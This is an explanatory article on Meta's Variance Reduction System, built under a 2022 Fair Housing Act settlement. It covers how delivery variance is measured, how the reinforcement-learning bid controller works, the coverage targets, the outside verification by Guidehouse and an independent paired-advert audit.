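Unlike the EU's AI Act and New York's hiring law, a US court settlement with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, set a fairness limit that a system had to meet. It required Meta to make the audiences of its housing adverts more closely resemble the people eligible to see them, to meet numerical targets, and to let an outside firm check the results. To do this, Meta built a controller trained by reinforcement learning, which university researchers have since tested without Meta's help.

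### The 2022 settlement

An advertiser can often afford to reach only part of its chosen audience, and the platform's algorithms select which part. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which those algorithms skewed delivery by gender and race even when the advertiser had chosen a neutral audience.

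On 21 June 2022 the US government sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act. The complaint, as summarised on the Justice Department's web page *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*, alleged that Meta's housing advertising discriminated by race, colour, religion, sex, disability, familial status and national origin, partly because the delivery algorithms relied on protected characteristics. Meta denied liability. The court approved a settlement six days later.

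Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Act. It also gave up a tool that let housing advertisers target people similar to their existing customers, and agreed not to offer those advertisers targeting options related to protected characteristics. It had to develop the Variance Reduction System (VRS), which covers only sex and race, two of the seven characteristics in the complaint.

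In January 2023 the two sides agreed on targets for VRS. The Justice Department announced that Meta would be under court oversight and regular review through 27 June 2026. Meta had to report its results every four months to Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta pays. Meta proposed the firm, and the department accepted it. According to Marketing Dive, the court had the final say in any dispute.

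### Computing a delivery variance

An impression is one showing of an advert to one user. Delivery variance is the share of an advert's impressions that would have to move between groups for the split to match that of the eligible audience. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one advert of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. Each person counts in proportion to how many adverts they saw in that time.

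Suppose a housing advert has had 1,000 impressions:

| Group | Share of eligible audience | Impressions | Share of impressions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 50% | 580 | 58% | 8 points |
| Hispanic | 20% | 190 | 19% | 1 point |
| Black | 20% | 120 | 12% | 8 points |
| Other | 10% | 110 | 11% | 1 point |

The delivery variance is half the sum of the differences:

(8 + 1 + 8 + 1)/2 = 9%

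For the advert's actual audience to match the eligible audience, 90 of the 1,000 impressions would have to go to different groups. That is within the settlement's 10% threshold, even though Black users received 40% fewer impressions than their eligible share. An advert could still pass if it were never shown to a group that makes up 10% of the eligible audience.

Weighting people by the adverts they see also affects the baseline. If equal numbers of men and women are eligible, but women see three adverts for every two that men see, women make up 60% of the weighted eligible audience. The target therefore depends partly on how Meta has delivered other adverts. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), an explainer based on the work by Imana and colleagues, argues that a fairness goal should not depend on past delivery.

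### How the controller adjusts a bid

Meta's engineers describe VRS in a 2023 paper. Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, explain that adverts compete in an auction for each space in a user's feed. The advert with the highest total bid wins. VRS multiplies one part of a housing advert's bid:

total bid = multiplier × advertiser's bid + quality bid

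The quality bid reflects how the advert affects the user's experience. If the advertiser's bid is 2, the quality bid is 1 and the best competing advert has a total of 4, multiplying the advertiser's bid by 1.5 produces a tie. Meta uses one fixed multiplier for every increase instead of calculating a new one for each auction. It chose a value that lifts a housing advert to the top about 40% of the time.

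For each user and housing advert, the controller receives a user summary and the sign of the advert's delivery variance for each group. The summary is a list of numbers from a model that predicts which adverts people click on. Meta excluded inputs to that model that contain or derive from protected attributes. The sign shows whether a group has had more or less than its eligible share. The controller doesn't receive the size of the gap, so it treats a shortfall of 0.1 percentage points the same as one of 20 points.

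The controller then chooses whether to raise the bid. During training, the reward arrives only after a batch of impressions. Each impression to a member of an under-served group adds 1, and each one to a member of an over-served group subtracts 1. If women are under-served and a batch of ten impressions goes to seven women and three men, the reward is 7 − 3 = 4.

The reward doesn't reveal which seven users were women. The controller learns to give each user a score so that the scores in a batch add up to the batch's reward. Over many batches, the kinds of user who appear more often in high-reward batches get higher scores. The most accurate score for a user is

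P(user is in an under-served group) − P(user is in an over-served group)

and the controller raises the bid when the score is positive. So although it never receives anyone's gender or race, it in effect learns to infer them from behaviour, and it changes which adverts people see on that basis. This raises the same objection as a fairness shield that treats people differently because of their group, except that here the use of group membership is harder to detect.

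Timmaraju and colleagues point out that the controller doesn't need to plan ahead, because its choices don't affect which user comes next and the variance measurement changes only between batches. They therefore didn't use standard reinforcement learning algorithms, and trained it on data from a simulator that adjusted bids at random. After training, the policy stays fixed, while the variance measurements and user summaries keep changing.

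Meta trains one controller for gender and another for race. VRS raises the bid only if both controllers select a raise, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. In a second version, VRS lowers the bid instead of leaving it unchanged. Suppose an advert has under-served both women and Black users. If the controllers make no errors, the second version raises the bid for Black women and lowers it for everyone else, including Black men and White women.

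VRS has no proven limit on delivery variance, whereas a fairness shield has one for approval rates. VRS only changes an advert's chances of winning an auction, and other bids may still be higher. This is one reason the settlement's targets allow some adverts to miss the threshold.

### Estimated race and privacy noise

Users can state their gender in their profiles, but Meta has no record of their race. It estimates race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census data on surnames and on the area where a person lives. Meta assigns a user to a racial group if the estimated probability passes 50%.

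Meta adds random noise to the impression counts, a technique called differential privacy, to prevent anyone from working out an individual's estimated race from the totals. It adds noise to each batch separately, so the errors build up. If the noise in each batch has a standard deviation of 2 impressions, the noise in the total after 100 batches has a standard deviation of 2 × √100 = 20. Impressions grow a hundredfold over the same period, so the error shrinks relative to the total, but more slowly than if Meta had added noise only once.

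Imana and colleagues question the need for this protection, because anyone who knows a person's surname and zip code can run BISG themselves. They also warn that Meta could blame the noise for any discrepancy an auditor finds. They say Meta has not told the public or Guidehouse how large the batches are or how strong the privacy protection is. Guidehouse's report of 30 October, *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), states that Meta's agreement with the Justice Department defines the noise parameters, so Guidehouse may know more than the researchers thought.

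### Results in simulation and in live auctions

Timmaraju and colleagues tested both versions of VRS in a simulator that replayed logged auctions, and then for two weeks in Meta's real auctions. They measured how far VRS reduced the share of housing adverts with a delivery variance above 10%, counting only adverts with at least 300 impressions:

| Test | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, raising bids only | 84% | 51% |
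| Simulation, raising and lowering bids | 92% | 68% |
| Live, raising bids only | 54% | 30% |
| Live, raising and lowering bids | 76% | 54% |

These are relative reductions. If 40% of adverts had been above the threshold for race, a 54% reduction would leave about 18% above it. The paper doesn't give the starting share, so readers can't calculate what share remained above the threshold.

Under every setting, VRS was less effective in live auctions than in simulation. Timmaraju and colleagues attribute this to the infrastructure needed to run VRS for real users and to differences between the simulator and the real auctions. The improvement was fastest in the first few days and usually levelled off after about two weeks. Meta then used VRS for all housing adverts in the US, and later voluntarily extended it to adverts for jobs and credit.

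### The coverage targets

The settlement measures success by coverage, which is the percentage of housing adverts whose delivery variance is within a threshold. It sets separate targets for sex and estimated race, for thresholds of 5% and 10%, and for two minimum numbers of impressions. The targets rose in stages during 2023. For adverts with at least 300 impressions, the target for estimated race at the 10% threshold went from 69.7% in April to 74.0% in August and 80.1% in December, where it stayed.

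The table compares the final targets with the results for two reporting periods. The figures for 2023 come from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* of 1 March 2024, and those for 2024 come from the October report.

| Adverts | Measure | Required | September–December 2023 | May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 300 impressions | Sex, within 10% | 90.2% | 93.8% | 93.7% |
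| | Sex, within 5% | 78.3% | 83.8% | 86.3% |
| | Race, within 10% | 80.1% | 81.3% | 83.8% |
| | Race, within 5% | 56.8% | 58.8% | 64.0% |
| More than 1,000 impressions | Sex, within 10% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 95.1% |
| | Sex, within 5% | 84.5% | 86.9% | 89.0% |
| | Race, within 10% | 81.0% | 82.3% | 85.5% |
| | Race, within 5% | 61.0% | 63.4% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target in both periods, and its results for race improved. The comparison isn't exact, because the 2023 figures cover only adverts that started and finished within the period, while the 2024 figures also include adverts that started earlier. In the later period, about one advert in six was still above the 10% threshold for race. Coverage doesn't measure how far an advert exceeds the threshold, so one with a variance of 11% counts the same as one with 60%.

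### What Guidehouse could check

For each housing advert, Meta gave Guidehouse the number of eligible and actual impressions in each group, but no records of individual users or impressions. Guidehouse recalculated the variances and coverage from these totals and got the same coverage figures as Meta. This rules out arithmetic errors in the final step, but the figures would still have matched if Meta had miscounted the impressions or left out some adverts.

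To test the earlier steps, Guidehouse created a synthetic dataset with 10 million users and 10,000 housing adverts. Each user had a surname, an area and a sex. Meta processed the data 30 times with its own software for sampling users, estimating race and counting impressions, and Guidehouse compared the output with its own calculations. The October report makes six observations, the first four from synthetic data and the other two from real adverts:

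1. Meta's selection of eligible users was consistent with random sampling. Meta aims to sample 6,000 people for each advert instead of measuring the whole audience.
2. Coverage calculated from a sample can differ from coverage for the whole audience. For race at the 5% threshold, the figures were 52.9% and 53.5%.
3. Privacy noise can change both variance and coverage.
4. The results depend on the probability threshold used to assign race. With a threshold of 60% instead of 50%, race coverage rose from 78.6% to 80.5% at the 10% variance threshold, but fell from 54.1% to 52.2% at the 5% one.
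5. Some samples of real users were smaller than Meta had requested.
6. The calculations left out some impressions, for example because Meta didn't know the user's sex or area.

Guidehouse concluded that none of these affected Meta's compliance. For the last two, it treated every seriously affected advert as if it had missed both thresholds. This lowered race coverage at the 10% threshold from 83.8% to 83.0%, still above the required 80.1%.

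Privacy noise could have a large effect on a single advert. One synthetic advert's variance ranged from 3.1% to 14.1% over the 30 runs, although the underlying data never changed. Across all the synthetic adverts with at least 300 impressions, the noise raised race coverage at the 10% threshold by about 0.6 percentage points. Guidehouse expected noise to lower coverage in the real data, because more adverts were just below the thresholds than just above them, so more would be pushed over a threshold than under it. An error of 0.6 points would not have mattered in mid-2024, when Meta exceeded the target for race coverage at the 10% threshold by 3.7 points, but it would have been about half of the 1.2-point margin in late 2023.

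The synthetic tests also helped uncover a fault in the real system. While investigating the results, Meta found that its software often returned too few eligible users. According to Guidehouse's March report, about 90% of samples between 24 November and 31 December 2023 contained at least three-quarters of the users requested. The expected figure was 99.9%, which Meta exceeded by mid-2024. Recalculating coverage from Meta's totals would not have exposed this fault.

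Guidehouse's standard for an adequate sample was lenient. It accepted samples of more than 385 users because they give a margin of error of five percentage points at 95% confidence, but that margin is as large as the lower variance threshold. A sample of 6,000 users gives a margin of about 1.3 points.

As in any announced audit, Meta knew it was processing test data. There is no evidence that it treated the data differently from real adverts, but Guidehouse had no independent way to check. Imana and colleagues recommend that a reviewer also place its own test adverts.

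### An audit with paired adverts

Imana and colleagues did this as ordinary advertisers. They ran each advert once with the housing label, which switches VRS on, and once without it. Meta can reject real housing adverts that lack the label, so the researchers used six adverts for other things: a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product.

Each audience contained 30,000 people from North Carolina voter records, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, White men and White women. Meta reports the region of the people who see an advert but not their race. The researchers therefore included only Black people from some regions and only White people from others, so that a viewer's region indicated their race. Every advert ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20 and received at least 1,100 impressions. Six adverts, two attributes and three audiences for each combination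 gave 36 pairs.

Without VRS, the variance for race was above 10% in all 18 pairs. With VRS, it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15 of them. Gender needed less correction, because the variance was already below 5% in 15 of 18 cases without VRS.

Meta doesn't publish the eligible shares needed to calculate these variances, so the researchers estimated the shares by averaging the results of all the adverts they had run with VRS. This gave 42% Black and 58% White, and 45% men and 55% women. The method is partly circular because it judges VRS against a baseline taken from VRS's own results. If the true eligible share of Black users had been 55% and VRS had wrongly steered every advert to 42%, the true variance would have been 13%, but the estimated variance would have been zero.

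A separate check makes such a large error unlikely. Meta can't match everyone in the voter records to an account, so the researchers uploaded each group's list separately and used Meta's estimates of how many people it had matched. The matched audience was 43% Black and 45% male, close to the estimated baseline. This check doesn't depend on how VRS delivered the adverts. However, Meta gives audience sizes only as ranges, and the check doesn't weight people by the number of adverts they see.

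The finding that VRS changes delivery by race doesn't depend on the baseline. Black users received 60–65% of the hair product's impressions without VRS and 43–44% with it. The number of adverts within each threshold is less certain, because an error of one or two points in the baseline could move some adverts across a threshold.

The audit also can't confirm Meta's coverage figures. All 18 race adverts passed, but even if they had been a random sample of housing adverts, that would show with 95% confidence only that more than about 85% of housing adverts pass. The 18 were not real housing adverts, and they covered two racial groups instead of four.

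VRS had much less effect on adverts labelled as being for jobs or credit. The researchers ran the hair-product advert under each label with three audiences, and 55–60% of impressions went to Black users. The variance stayed above 10%. Meta had extended VRS to these categories voluntarily, and the settlement set no targets for them. This evidence comes from a single advert, but it suggests that VRS may not work equally well in every category Meta says it covers.

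### Fewer people reached, at a higher cost

In the same 36 pairs, the adverts with VRS reached 9.82% fewer people on average and cost 12.02% more per person reached. These are largely the same finding, because reaching 9.82% fewer people on a fixed budget raises the cost per person by about 10.9%. Averaging over different adverts can account for the rest of the increase.

Imana and colleagues attribute the difference to VRS. They ran the two copies of each advert on different audiences to stop them competing with each other, but the copies then faced different competing adverts. They repeated each comparison on three audiences to reduce this problem. The housing label might also change delivery in ways unrelated to VRS, and the experiment could not separate those effects from the effect of VRS. Meta doesn't tell advertisers how VRS changes their bids or costs, so advertisers can't work this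 out from their own accounts. The paper doesn't include a response from Meta.

Levelling down means reducing a gap between groups by making the better-served group worse off without helping the other. A lender can do this by refusing more people in the better-served group. Imana and colleagues looked at how many people in each group the hair product advert reached, in three comparisons by race and three by gender. In four of the six, both groups lost viewers when VRS was on. In another, one group lost many viewers and the other gained few or none.

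The researchers then tried a simpler method, splitting a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, White men and White women. They compared the result with a single $20 campaign under VRS. In the vast majority of 36 comparisons, the split budget reached more people in every group at a lower cost per person, so fairer delivery did not require the loss of reach seen under VRS.

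Splitting a budget equally between groups doesn't guarantee equal impressions, because some groups cost more to reach. Advertisers usually don't know the race of the people in their audience, so Meta would have to estimate it and divide the budget for them. Openly using estimated race to decide who sees a housing advert would be easier to audit than a controller that infers group membership from behaviour, but it might also be easier to challenge in court. Imana and colleagues present the method as evidence that better options exist, not as a finished replacement.

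### Gaps in the settlement terms

Some of these problems arise from the settlement itself, which counts impressions instead of people. Imana and colleagues give the example of an advert that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times. Half of the impressions go to each gender, so if the eligible audience is evenly split, the variance is zero. They recommend measuring the number of different people an advert reaches. They also suggest a rule that VRS must not reduce an advert's total impressions, which would help prevent levelling down.

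Another gap is that every advert counts equally towards coverage, whether it has 1,000 impressions or a million. Meta could therefore meet a target of 81% while leaving the largest 19% of adverts uncorrected. To estimate the effect, the researchers used data on about 33,000 political adverts with 1.3 billion impressions in total. The largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of those impressions. At the 5% variance threshold, where the target for race is 61%, leaving out the largest 39% would exempt 90.3% of impressions.

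This calculation shows what the terms allow, not what Meta did, and housing adverts may have a different range of sizes. Guidehouse's figures provide some evidence that Meta didn't use such a strategy, because coverage was higher for adverts with more than 1,000 impressions than for all adverts with at least 300. But an advert with 1,000 impressions is still small, so very large adverts could have done worse without much effect on the total. Guidehouse could check this by using data it already receives to calculate the share of all impressions that belongs to adverts within the threshold. Imana and colleagues recommend a similar analysis, along with separate targets for small and large adverts.

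The settlement also measures race and sex separately. Suppose the eligible audience is split equally among Black men, Black women, White men and White women, and half of an advert's impressions go to Black women and half to White men. The variance is zero for both race and sex, although no Black man or White woman has seen the advert. Ebadolahi lists this among the kinds of discrimination that VRS doesn't prevent, along with discrimination based on disability or national origin, which were both part of the original complaint.

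### After June 2026

The settlement's term was due to end on 27 June 2026. The Justice Department's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists five Guidehouse reports, the latest from October 2024 and revised that December. Meta had to report every four months, so several more should have followed before the term ended, but it is unclear whether Guidehouse published them.

It is also unclear whether the parties extended the term or whether Meta still runs VRS. Without an extension, the coverage targets and outside review ended with the settlement, and Meta could weaken or switch off the system without breaching the agreement. The Fair Housing Act would still apply, but it sets no limit on delivery variance. Outsiders could repeat the paired experiment, which used 72 adverts with a combined budget of $1,440, to test whether the housing label still changes who sees an advert.
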